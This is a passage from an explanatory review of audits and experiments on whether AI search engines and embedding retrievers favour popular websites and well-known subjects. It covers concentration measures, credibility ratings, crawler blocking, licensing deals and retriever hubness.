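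A more recent audit found a larger difference in concentration. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. The five most common sites received 20.0% of the citations in AI Overviews, but 47.0% of the links on the ordinary first page of results. For the 100 most common sites, the shares were 57.1% and 72.3%.

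Social media probably explains much of this. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit supplied 49.9% of first-page links but only 14.2% of citations in AI Overviews. They are among the most popular websites in the world, so an engine that cites them less will appear to favor lesser-known sites more, even if it replaces them with established newspapers.

### How extra searches could reach further

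The usual explanation for these differences is query fan-out, which means running several searches for one question. Google says in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that the technique helps it "dive deeper into the web". Zhang and colleagues also think AI engines probably return different domains because they break up the user's question.

For the earlier question about a lawn full of weeds, a small nursery's page on pulling dandelions might rank 60th, behind the big gardening magazines. For the narrower search "remove weeds without chemicals", the same page might rank second, because few pages deal with exactly that. If the engine collects the top results of every search, the nursery's page becomes a candidate source for the answer, although a person who typed the original question would not have seen it.

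Suppose the engine runs four searches, including one with the original question, and each returns ten pages that the others don't. If the engine picked its citations at random from these 40 pages, on average 75% would come from outside the original top ten, even though it had no preference for obscure sites. Real searches would overlap more. Kirsten and colleagues give an example in which Gemini turned a question about a US health commission into separate searches for its "goals" and its "objectives", which would presumably return many of the same pages.

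So fan-out should lead to different pages, but not always to less popular sites. Narrow searches help small specialist sites that cover one thing well, but also very large sites, such as Wikipedia, that have a page about nearly everything. This fits Kirsten and colleagues' finding that AI Overviews went far beyond Google's top results while staying with sites of similar popularity.

Outsiders can't test this explanation directly for most engines. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, point out that an engine's own searches vary and that outside observers can't hold them constant. Any measured citation rate is therefore an average over searches the researcher didn't choose.

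ChatGPT is a partial exception, because the data its website sends to the browser includes the searches it ran. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this data to count an average of 1.06 searches per answer for GPT-5.3 Instant, 1.45 for GPT-5.5 Instant, 2.36 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 11.82 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Fan-out, or running several searches for one answer, could therefore explain a lot for GPT-5.4 Thinking and very little for GPT-5.3 Instant.

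Even the models that usually ran one search cited pages that were hard to find elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues collected five pages of Google results for each of 80 questions and also ran each question 20 times through OpenAI's API. Together, the Google results and API runs contained only 28.3% of the pages and 50.3% of the sites that GPT-5.3 Instant cited on the ChatGPT website. Something other than the number of searches must explain this. One possibility is that the model rewords questions, since GPT-5.3 Instant never searched for the user's exact words in the runs that the researchers could observe. Another is that ChatGPT orders its results differently. *What Drives AI Citations?* also found that AI engines cite mostly from the top of their own ranking, which differs from Google's and Bing's.

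Variation between answers might help small sites too. Over 20 runs of the same question, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved 132 different pages on average, and 44.5% of the pages turned up in only one run. Far more pages therefore have a chance of being cited across many users than in any single answer. But sites varied less between runs than individual pages did, so some of the variety comes from different pages on the same site. Pages that came up repeatedly were also more likely to be cited.

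### Are lesser-known sources worse?

Even if all of this is true, a critic could object that lesser-known sources are not necessarily better. Some sites have few readers because they are unreliable, and a ranking that favours established sites may protect users from them. Grossman and colleagues take this concern seriously, and report that an AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. It cited several sources, but the only one that said Paul had won was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

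They also checked the credibility of sources for their questions about politicians, using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Sites with medium or low credibility made up 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the sources of AI Overviews with ordinary search results for 3,103 health questions. Ordinary results scored higher on four of six quality measures, such as whether a page discloses its interests, with no clear difference on the other two.

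But the differences are mostly small. In the political comparison, AI Overviews were less than one percentage point worse than ordinary search, and the lowest class of sites supplied at most 0.6% of any system's sources. In the wider set of queries, neither AI system was significantly more likely to cite sites with security threats. The largest gap in the health study was 0.19 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions.

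Obscurity also doesn't seem to explain the poorer ratings. Zhang and colleagues converted Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to a scale from −10 (least factual) to 10 (most factual). Google averaged 2.54 and Bing 4.38. Four of the six AI engines scored between the two, while ChatGPT (2.48) and Gemini (2.16) fell slightly below Google. If lesser-known sites lowered the scores, Copilot should have done badly, since its sites were the least popular. It scored 2.79, higher than both Google and ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's sites were the most popular.

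Wikipedia affects these averages more than any small site does, because it scores −0.9 and accounts for about a third of all rated links and 41% of Gemini's. Gemini's poor result therefore reflects its reliance on one of the world's best-known websites more than any tendency to cite obscure ones.

Xu and colleagues answer the objection most directly, because they looked separately at the sites that Google's first page left out. These sites made up 29.8% of the domains in AI Overviews. They averaged 0.757 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on several sets of expert and public ratings, compared with 0.724 for cited sites that were also on the first page. Posts from social media and similar platforms made up 3.4% of the citations from outside the first page, compared with 18.5% of those from the first page.

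AI Overviews as a whole averaged 0.732 for credibility, against 0.611 for all first-page links. But most readers don't give all those links equal attention. Google's first result alone was more credible than AI Overviews, at 0.777 against 0.740. The two were nearly equal when the comparison covered the top five results, and AI Overviews were ahead only when it covered ten or more. A person who usually clicks on the first link would therefore not get more credible results by switching to AI Overviews.

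None of these ratings covers obscure sites well. Zhang and colleagues found credibility ratings for only 9% to 29% of each engine's domains, and Grossman and colleagues found them for about half of the sources on politicians. Raters mostly assess news outlets, and they probably started with the well-known ones. The evidence shows that the rated sites in AI answers are about as reliable as those in ordinary search, but it doesn't show whether a little-known nursery's site or hobby blog is reliable. Grossman and colleagues suggest that search companies could pay for independent evaluations of niche sites, which would let them keep a variety of sources without guessing at their quality.

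Even reliable extra sources may add little to an answer. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the topics in all the engines' answers to a question, then measured how many each engine covered. The AI systems covered 71% to 78% on average and Google's ordinary results covered 78%, mostly through the first five links. An AI system shared only 60% to 68% of topics with ordinary search, so readers would see a somewhat different selection of topics but not a broader one.

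Not every audit finds that AI search reaches lesser-known sources. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 for *The Rise of AI Search*. They found that Google's AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited websites significantly more than ordinary search did, and to the long tail significantly less. AI Overviews also included more low-credibility sources. Grossman and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the same product, though both studies used Amazon shopping searches and questions from Natural Questions among their queries.

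## Why the audits disagree

Grossman's team and Aral's team reached opposite conclusions about AI Overviews, and the reason is unclear. Grossman's team got the same result from other locations and on desktop computers instead of phones, so those choices probably don't explain the difference. Timing might, because Grossman's team collected its data later and Google could have changed the product in between, but nobody has tested this.

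Most of the other disagreements are easier to explain. Some researchers measure how unequally citations are distributed, while others measure whether they favor well-known sources, and they use different baselines. They also count different units, ask the engines different questions and access the same engine in different ways, all of which change the results.

### Concentrated on whom, and compared with what?

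Citations can be highly concentrated without favouring the outlet with the biggest audience. In IPPR's test of 100 news queries, ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC, which gets 40% of the traffic to UK news outlets whose owners Carragher and Carley could identify. This counts against AI search for anyone worried about a few outlets dominating the news, but it is also evidence that AI search doesn't simply follow popularity.

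In the same test, according to Tobitt, the top news brand on each tool received on average four times as many links as the runner-up. But Nielsen (2026) points out in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* that the most-linked brands varied by tool and differed from the most popular outlets in the UK.

The baseline matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues found, using a Gini index, that ChatGPT spread its citations slightly more evenly than Google spread its links, while Carragher and Carley found ChatGPT's news citations more concentrated than news traffic. Both findings can be right, because the studies cover different sets of sites and Google's results may be more concentrated than audiences are. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) compared chatbots with Google News on 24 topics and found that the chatbots spread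 attention less evenly. Google News gathers coverage from many outlets, so it is probably a tougher baseline than an ordinary results page.

Researchers can also compare engines with one another. Among the Chinese and American engines in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), the most-cited website's share of citations ranged from 3.1% on DeepSeek to 20.0% on Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot. To test whether an engine favours its parent company's websites, the researchers compared those websites' share of the engine's citations with their share on the other engines. This controls for qualities that lead every engine to cite a site, such as good articles, but it would also hide a bias that all the engines have in common.

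The right baseline depends on the purpose. A reader deciding whether to switch from Google should care about Google's results, while a competition regulator would care more about audiences. Neither comparison shows popularity bias, because the audits did not measure how relevant the sources were.

### One engine, three Gini values

Three audits of general web citations give very different Gini values for the same engines.

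| Engine | Zhang and colleagues | *Don't Measure Once* | Allaham and Diakopoulos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Gemini | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Copilot | 0.86 | not tested | 0.49 |
| Google AI Mode | 0.85 | 0.78 | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues had by far the largest sample, with queries on a wide range of subjects. *Don't Measure Once*, by researchers in Switzerland, used only 32 German questions, repeated them daily for about six weeks, and averaged separate indices for four commercial subjects. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) used 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment, mainly to look for AI-written pages among the sources.

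The size of the sample alone can move the index a long way. If every site on the list has at least one citation, as is the case when researchers count only cited sites, the Gini has a ceiling of roughly:

highest possible Gini = 1 − (number of sites / number of citations)

Every cited site has at least one citation, so an engine that averages two citations per site can't have a Gini coefficient above 0.5, even if one site receives all the extra citations. Zhang and colleagues found Copilot's citations the most concentrated of the AI engines they audited, while Allaham and Diakopoulos found them the least concentrated. The first audit collected about a million Copilot citations to at most 124,287 sites, so a Gini of 0.88 was possible. In the second, Copilot cited 6,007 different pages on 3,286 sites, so its Gini could not have been much higher than it was unless it cited the same pages many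 times.

The list of sites matters too. As the earlier example of four sources cited 1, 1, 2 and 6 times showed, uncited sites raise the Gini but leave the HHI alone. Two of them are enough to take the Gini from 0.40 to 0.60. In general, if an engine cites *n* sites out of a list of *m*:

Gini over the whole list = 1 − (*n* / *m*) × (1 − Gini over cited sites)

Counting the sites an engine never cited can reverse a ranking based on the Gini coefficient. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the four engines together cited 7,675 sites, of which ChatGPT cited 3,964 and Perplexity 1,750. If the calculation for each engine includes all 7,675 sites instead of only those it cited, ChatGPT's Gini rises from 0.65 to 0.82 and Perplexity's from 0.56 to 0.90, so Perplexity's citations go from more evenly spread than ChatGPT's to less evenly spread. Both calculations are valid. The first measures how evenly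 an engine divides its citations among the sites it uses, and the second also rises when an engine uses fewer sites.

Pooling citations from several engines can also make AI search look more concentrated by Gini, and less concentrated by HHI, than the separate engines are. Allaham and Diakopoulos's Gini for all four engines together was 0.68, higher than for any one of them. The HHI of combined citations, however, can never exceed the weighted average of the engines' separate HHIs, and it falls below that average when the engines' most-cited sources differ. Carragher and Carley calculated their figures separately for each system for this reason.

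The HHI and the top 20 sites' share of citations are safer than the Gini for comparing engines, because a long tail of rarely cited sites barely affects either. Researchers who use the Gini should draw the same number of citations from each engine and use the same list of sites.

### Pages, websites and owners

Suppose the ten citations in the example all go to different pages, and the source with six citations is a gardening magazine. If each page counts as a source, every source has one citation, so the Gini is 0 and the HHI is 0.10. If each website counts as a source, the HHI is the original 0.42. If the magazine's owner also owns the site with two citations, counting by owner gives three sources with 8, 1 and 1 citations, and the HHI is 0.66.

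So audits that count pages will tend to find more variety than audits that count websites. Grouping websites by owner can raise measured concentration (HHI) but not lower it, and this applies to the baseline as well as to citations. Carragher and Carley found that, averaged over five AI systems, the HHI of citations was 445 points above that of traffic when they counted outlets and 600 points above it when they counted owners, on a 10,000-point scale. But the ratio of citation HHI to traffic HHI fell from 1.57 to 1.38. AI search therefore looks worse for ownership than for outlets if an audit reports the difference, and better if it reports the ratio.

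A news site could gain citations while losing readers, and publishers may care more about the visitors an engine sends them than about how often it cites them. Nielsen writes that AI tools send news publishers far fewer visitors than established platforms do, and that these visits seem much more concentrated on a few publishers than visits from search, social media or news aggregators.

### The same question, asked twice

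Generative search engines can cite different sources each time they answer the same question. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sources that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Two answers with six sources each and three in common score 0.33.

*Don't Measure Once* repeated each question up to ten times and compared runs no more than a day apart. Average similarity was 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject. Answers from consecutive days were about as similar (0.34 to 0.42), so most of the variation seems to come from chance inside the engine rather than changes on the web.

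Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, tested this over shorter intervals by sending 200 queries about running gear to three engines every ten minutes for four hours. Citation shares still varied, although few web pages change that fast. On Gemini, the share of the top site, Runner's World, ranged from 5.3% to 7.7%.

Sielinski argues that researchers should report a citation share as an estimate with a margin of error, calculated with the bootstrap. This involves drawing 200 answers at random from the 200 collected, allowing repeats, and recalculating the share. Researchers do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In one batch from OpenAI's search, Tom's Guide had about 9.5% of the citations on running gear, with a range of 5.5% to 12.5%, and Runner's World had about 6%, with a range of 4% to 8%. Because the ranges overlap,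 that batch alone could not show which was ahead. Across repeated batches, Tom's Guide was the most-cited site on that engine, with a fairly steady 9.4% to 12.5%, so its lead was probably real.

A margin of error from one batch doesn't account for changes from day to day. On the first of nine days, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders, with a range of 2.4% to 4.2%. It received almost none on the other days, and its nine-day average was 0.5%. Asking more questions on the first day would not have revealed the drop.

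*Don't Measure Once* recommends running each question at least seven times to estimate how often answers mention a brand, because the standard error then falls below 0.10. But the researchers estimated that error from subsets of ten existing runs, which they acknowledge understates the error of fresh runs. A single run had a standard error of 0.37. For independent runs, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so getting below 0.10 would take about 14.

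The two papers also disagree on which engine is most consistent. In *Don't Measure Once*, Gemini had the most similar answers (0.51), while Perplexity scored 0.28. Sielinski found about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity. One possible reason is that *Don't Measure Once* collected answers from the engines' websites, whereas Sielinski used their APIs, at least for Perplexity and OpenAI.

All this seriously weakens claims about particular outlets, especially from a small test such as IPPR's, but it matters less for claims about overall concentration. When Sielinski ranked sites by citation share, the shape of the distribution hardly changed from sample to sample, even as individual sites changed rank. Chance also doesn't explain the differences between engines. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice and got a similarity of 0.66 between the two sets of AI Overviews, but only 0.18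 between AI Overviews and ordinary search results.

### Apps and programming interfaces

Many researchers collect answers through an API, the interface companies provide for other software, because it is faster than typing questions into a website. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a study by researchers in Hamburg, compared the two methods using more than 24,000 answers to German news questions over five weeks. It found that the website's sources matched mainstream popularity more closely, while the API tended to cite encyclopedias and lesser-known sources.

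The Decoder reported that about 45.5% of the sources on ChatGPT's website matched the top German news brands, compared with 27.3% through the API. Public broadcasters made up 34.6% of sources on the website and 12.2% through the API. An audit could therefore conclude that ChatGPT favours famous sources or reaches obscure ones, depending on whether the auditors used only the website or only the API.

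How the answers were collected affects some of the evidence on both sides. Grossman and colleagues checked that their automated searches gave the same kind of results as a person's browser, but only for ordinary search and AI Overviews. They collected Gemini's answers through its API, so their finding that Gemini cites less popular sites may not hold for the Gemini app. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected answers from the engines' websites to see what users see.

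### Blocked crawlers

The 21 publishers that Gemini never cited, including CNN, Reuters and Nature, had opted out by naming "Google-Extended" in their robots.txt files. The opt-out stops Google from using a site's pages to train future Gemini models or as sources for Gemini's answers. Each of the 21 still appeared for at least 20 queries in both ordinary search and AI Overviews.

Blocking can't explain all of Gemini's shift towards smaller sites, since Gemini was still significantly less likely to cite popular sites after Grossman and colleagues controlled for blocking and site type. AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less than ordinary search did, which is puzzling because Google says that the opt-out doesn't affect AI Overviews or search rankings. Perhaps the sites that block share some other feature that AI Overviews avoid, such as paywalls, but the study can't establish this.

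Blocking should affect audits of news much more than audits of the web in general. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 8.9% of the top million websites fully blocked Google-Extended and 6.0% blocked Perplexity's crawler, while 4.0% blocked even Google's ordinary search crawler. Blocking is far more common among the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied. Even among 14 popular misinformation sites that they checked by hand, all in the world's top 10,000 websites, nine had a robots.txt file that fully blocked no AI crawler. Blocking therefore removes outlets that are both prominent and reliable, which can make an engine look less biased towards well-known sources and less careful about quality.

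### Do licensing deals raise an outlet's share?

Some news sites block all the popular AI crawlers except one, because they have a licensing deal with the company that runs it. A deal can therefore raise an outlet's citations by giving the engine access to its site. It is harder to tell whether engines also favour their partners over other sites they can read.

Outlets with deals do receive more citations. In OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which covers 129.3 million citations and 91 deals, pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal received 48% more citations on ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one. The two companies conclude that OpenAI visibly rewards its partners. But the same pages received 46% more citations across all seven AI platforms, which suggests that most of the advantage does not come from OpenAI's treatment of them, even though the average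 includes ChatGPT and the figure for the other six must be a little lower. OpenAI probably signed deals with publishers that engines would have cited anyway.

BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* reaches a similar view. Partner publishers received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, far more than on other platforms. But by March 2026 OpenAI had 17 partnerships to Google's one, and seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the whole study were OpenAI partners. The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, was also Gemini's most common source in IPPR's test, appearing in 53% of answers, so the agreement can't fully explain its prominence.

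The Hamburg comparison is better evidence that deals matter, because it compares the same outlets on two versions of ChatGPT. Welt and Bild belong to Axel Springer, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Together they supplied about 13% of references on the website but 2% through the API. Welt ranked first on the website and 61st through the API, while Bild fell from fifth to 158th. Part of this gap comes from the website's general preference for established outlets, since public broadcasters did better there too. But the broadcasters' share was not quite three times as high on the website, while the Springer titles' share was more than six times as high. The website therefore seems to favour Springer in particular, and the deal is an obvious possible reason. But this is one publisher in one country, and OpenAI does not explain why the two versions differ.

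### A study that could settle the dispute

A better audit would measure relevance as well as prominence. Researchers would put several thousand real questions, including many on obscure subjects, to the consumer apps and to ordinary search engines. They would record every page the engine retrieved, cited or not. Judges who can't see the publisher would then rate how well each page answers the question. If well-known publishers' pages receive more citations than equally good pages from unknown ones, the engine has a popularity bias. The size of the gap at each step would show where the bias arises.

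Chen and Koudas recommend that studies cover retrieval and compare pages within the same website. Comparing pages within a site is the right way to find out which features of a page matter, but it can't reveal a preference for famous publishers, because the pages in each comparison share a publisher. To detect one, researchers would need pairs of similar pages from different sites, or experiments that show a model the same text under different publishers' names.

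The number of repetitions should depend on what an audit measures. To estimate an engine's overall leaning, asking a new question is more efficient than repeating an old one. To estimate how often one page gets cited, researchers need many runs of the same question, spread over several weeks so that one odd day doesn't distort the result. They should publish the results for each engine separately, with both the HHI and the Gini, and say which sites the calculation includes.

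Researchers need to analyse access separately, for example by leaving out sites that block the engine's crawler and seeing how much the result changes. To study licensing, they could follow publishers that sign deals at different times and compare each one's citation share on the partner's engine with its share on other engines, before and after signing. If an outlet's share rises only on ChatGPT after a deal with OpenAI, its general popularity can't be the reason. Comparing that outlet with others that unblocked the crawler at about the same time without signing a deal would help to separate the effect of access from favouritism.

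The hardest data to get would be the pages that an engine retrieved and then left out, because most engines don't reveal them.

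## Whether retrievers favour well-known subjects

Researchers can see a retriever's whole ranking if they run it themselves on a collection they control. Most tests of this kind compare subjects rather than publishers, measuring whether the retriever finds the right page as easily for an obscure person or place as for a famous one. If it doesn't, the language model has to answer questions about obscure subjects from the wrong pages or from what it learned in training.

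### Rare names and shared names

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong et al., 2021) introduced the classic test, EntityQuestions, which is built from Wikidata. It covers 24 kinds of fact, with up to 1,000 questions for each, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" A retriever scored a point if any of its top 20 Wikipedia passages contained the answer.

The researchers compared BM25 with DPR, an embedding retriever trained on Google's Natural Questions. DPR scored 80.1% on Natural Questions and BM25 scored 64.4%, but on EntityQuestions DPR scored 49.7% and BM25 scored 72.0%. On questions about birthplaces, DPR scored 25.4% and BM25 scored 75.3%. The researchers then sorted subjects by the number of Wikipedia links pointing to them. DPR did well on the most-linked subjects, but its accuracy dropped quickly on rarer ones. BM25's accuracy depended less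 on how many links a subject had, probably because an unusual name is a rare word and BM25 gives rare words the most weight.

Obscurity was only part of the problem, because DPR could find obscure people once it had been trained on the type of question. When Sciavolino and colleagues retrained it on birthplace questions about people whose names shared no words with the names in the test, its score on birthplaces rose to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. The retraining spread out the passages that answer birthplace questions, which had been hard to tell apart because they were bunched together in the embedding space. But it also lowered DPR's score on Natural Questions by 17 points.

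Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, studied names shared by a famous and an obscure subject, such as "Abe Lincoln", the name of both a US president and a trombonist. They defined the famous subject as the one whose Wikipedia page had the most views in October 2019, and wrote roughly 80,000 queries that each fit only one namesake. The table shows how often the right page came first for questions about people.

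| Retriever | Famous namesake | Obscure namesake |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches words) | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| DPR (embeddings) | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| BLINK (identifies the subject, then ranks pages) | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Bootleg (also identifies the subject) | 77.1% | 59.1% |

TF-IDF, the word-matching system, had the largest relative gap here. This doesn't necessarily contradict the EntityQuestions result, because a rare name helps a word matcher only if no other subject shares it. When the question was about the obscure person, TF-IDF ranked a namesake's page above the right one 76.1% of the time, compared with 27.0% for DPR.

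To make sure that each question had one correct subject, the researchers dropped every property that two namesakes shared. They therefore asked different questions about each namesake, such as which wars Napoleon fought in and which sport his rugby-playing namesake plays. Part of the gap may come from these differences rather than from fame.

### Retrievers that look for the answer they expect

Retrievers have improved a lot since 2021, and many are now built on large language models, which encode far more knowledge about the world. That knowledge may bias a retriever towards pages that mention the answer it predicts, rather than pages that address the question.

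Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested this with pairs of one-sentence passages. For a question about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, one passage gave it as India and the other as Bulgaria. To see which answer a retriever expected, they used the part of the underlying language model that predicts words:

expectation score = log *p*(India) − log *p*(Bulgaria)

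They kept only pairs with a positive score, meaning that the model considered the standard answer more likely, and sampled 1,000 for each of eight retrievers. In a harder version, the passage with the expected answer was about something else, so "Mukul Roy died in India" competed with the passage about Bulgarian citizenship. The table gives the results for five of the retrievers.

| Retriever | Preferred the expected answer (no bias: 50%) | Preferred it even in a passage about the wrong fact (no bias: 0%) |
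|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The higher an answer's expectation score, the more the retriever favoured the passage containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52 in the simpler test. This preference seems to come from the language model rather than the retrieval training. For Qwen3-Embedding 8B, expectation scores from the original language model gave a correlation of 0.46 before retrieval training, compared with 0.47 after it.

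The first column is weak evidence of a fault, because the expected answer is the standard one from the database and the alternative is a random substitute that may well be false. The second column is more worrying, since a passage about where Roy died doesn't answer a question about citizenship. But the result varies widely by type of fact. Qwen3-Embedding 8B never made this mistake on questions about diplomatic relations and always made it on questions about what category a thing belongs to, so some replacement sentences were probably much closer in meaning to the question than others.

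Favouring an expected answer is also different from favouring a famous one. India is the expected answer for Roy because he is Indian. The paper's closest test of popularity bias uses QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. For each question, Avigad and colleagues picked a correct answer from the model's five most likely predictions and compared it with correct answers that the model ranked below twentieth. Every retriever tended to place evidence for the familiar answer higher in its top 100 passages. Someone who asks for treatments for an illness, for example, could get pages about the best-known one. However, the collection probably also has more passages about familiar answers, which would give them more chances to appear, and the researchers did not correct for this.

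### Subjects that retrievers rarely find

Another approach is to measure how easy each subject is to find, whatever the question. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of seven million Wikidata entries and kept those with an English Wikipedia page. Each entry links to related entries. For example, the entry for a particular St Martin's Church might link to Romanesque architecture, so a search based on the Wikipedia paragraph about Romanesque architecture ought to find the church.

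The researchers mixed the church's paragraph with 799 paragraphs about subjects that have no direct link to Romanesque architecture, and checked whether the retriever ranked the church in the top 50. They repeated this for each of the church's related entries. The retrieval probability score (RPS) is the share of successes:

RPS = (number of related entries whose search returns the subject in the top *k*) / (number of related entries)

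With *k* = 50 and 800 candidates, a retriever that ranked at random would score 0.06. Contriever averaged about 0.11, so it missed the subject in nearly nine cases out of ten. ReasonIR, a newer retriever built for harder questions, did much better but still usually missed some groups of subjects.

These failures were predictable from the subject's embedding. Given only that embedding, a simple model similar to the classifier that Valentini and colleagues used on documents could estimate the subject's score, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 depending on the retriever.

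Taghavi and colleagues did not sort the subjects by fame, so the study can't show whether the ones that retrievers miss are obscure. Most Wikipedia subjects get little attention, so the low average mainly describes little-known subjects, but famous ones might do just as badly. The searches are also artificial, because people rarely use a paragraph about one thing to look for another. EntityQuestions remains the clearer evidence on fame, even though it tested a retriever that is now five years old.

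### Hubs

A retriever can also favour hubs, the documents that it returns for many unrelated queries. To measure this, researchers run a set of queries and count how many top-*k* lists each document appears in. They then calculate the skewness of these counts:

skewness = average of ((count − mean) / standard deviation)³

Cubing makes large deviations dominate, so a few documents with enormous counts produce a high skewness. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0.

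*HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6,980 queries and 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries and web passages, taking the top ten results for each query. It compared methods of pooling, the step that turns the lists of numbers for a passage's words into one list for the whole passage. Two of the models used hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with much more room far from the centre than ordinary space.

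The results are hard to interpret without a baseline. The 6,980 lists of 10 passages have 69,800 places in total. If a retriever filled them at random from the 100,000 passages, a given passage would have a 49.8% chance of appearing in none of the lists ((1 − 10/100,000)^6,980). The table adds this baseline and the average number of lists per passage among those that appeared at least once.

| Retriever and pooling method | Skewness | Passages never retrieved | Lists per retrieved passage |
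|---|---|---|---|
| Random retrieval | 1.2 | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| Hyperbolic model, the researchers' new pooling | 17.0 | 61.60% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary model, plain averaging | 71.3 | 74.30% | 2.7 |
| Hyperbolic model, one summary token | 141.4 | 97.45% | 27.4 |

With the last method, about 2,550 passages filled all the lists. This failure is weak evidence about the retrievers people use, because it came from an experimental model with a pooling method that also did badly on general tests. The ordinary model, which is a better guide, left out about 50% more passages than random retrieval would.

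Random retrieval isn't the ideal either. A good retriever should never return the passages that answer none of the 6,980 queries, so the right share may well be above 50%, and it isn't known whether 61.60% is too high.

The share also depends on the size of the collection. *MINER* (2026), a study of image search, ran 8,231 queries over only 3,248 images, so each image would appear in about 25 top-ten lists if exposure were even. Random retrieval would miss practically none of the images, but 1.6% never appeared and one appeared 212 times.

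Chang and colleagues' topic-level retrievability, which compares documents only within groups of similar queries, scores each document by its rank:

retrievability of *d* = average over the group's queries of 1 / log(1 + rank of *d*)

Documents outside the top 100 score zero. A drawback of this method is that a group with a single query has a Gini of about 0.18 for any retriever, because the document in first place scores far more than the one in hundredth. Chang and colleagues report a matching lowest group score of 0.1843 for all five systems. The average across groups ranged only from 0.28 to 0.31, so it barely distinguishes the systems.

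The retrievers differed more in the most uneven groups, where the Gini coefficient was 0.74 for BM25 and 0.54 for the embedding retriever. The embedding retriever also scored about twice as high as BM25 for relevance, so spreading exposure more evenly did not reduce its quality on this collection.

### Central is not the same as famous

Hubs arise because some embeddings lie near the centre of the collection, which makes them fairly close to everything. In a space with many dimensions, distances can be nearly equal, and being slightly closer to everything is then often enough to put a document in many lists. If the coordinates are independent, the spread of distances relative to their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, the relative spread is about a sixteenth of what it is with three.

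Nearest-neighbour search can favour some items over others even when none is better known. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, generated sets of 500 random points in up to 10,000 dimensions. The points did not represent texts or subjects, but they appeared more unequally among one another's nearest neighbours as the number of dimensions increased.

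Madhu and colleagues give an example from a Samsung television manual. When asked about the guide to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, the retriever GTE returned a page on adjusting the picture quality. That page is not prominent, but it was one of the generic pages that GTE tended to return for any question.

Pages about famous subjects could still have more central embeddings, since these subjects come up in many contexts and their pages may cover more topics. Researchers could test this by comparing hub counts with page views, but none of these studies did. Without that comparison, high skewness is evidence that a retriever returns the same pages for many queries, but it does not establish popularity bias.

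### Crowding

Well-known subjects could also have an advantage simply because people write more about them. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, turn this idea into a formula. Suppose that the nursery from the earlier lawn example has the only good page on a rare moss, and that many other sites cover common lawn moss. Draw a ball around the embedding of a question about the rare moss, just large enough to reach the nursery's page. Any other page inside the ball is closer to the question and will rank higher. The probability that there is no such page is:

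*P* ≈ exp(−*MρV*)

- *P* is the probability that the right page comes first.
- *M* is the number of documents in the collection.
- *ρ* is the density around the question, meaning the share of the collection per unit of volume.
- *V* is the volume of the ball.

The product *MρV* is therefore the average number of other pages inside the ball. If pages are scattered independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is exp(−*MρV*). The nursery's page then ranks first 90% of the time when the average is 0.1, 37% when it is 1, and 5% when it is 3. Each new article on common moss raises *M* and lowers the nursery's chance of ranking first, even though its own page hasn't changed.

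Most systems retrieve several pages, so Ashrafi and Roth also work out when a page drops off a shortlist of length *L*:

critical number of competing documents = *L* / *I*

Here *I* is the share of competing documents that fall inside the ball. If one article in 1,000 on common moss does so and the shortlist has 20 places, the critical number of competing articles is 20,000. By the same Poisson calculation, the nursery's page would make the list 99.7% of the time with 10,000 competing articles, 47% with 20,000 and 0.02% with 40,000, which is the sudden collapse the paper warns about.

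### Do the assumptions hold?

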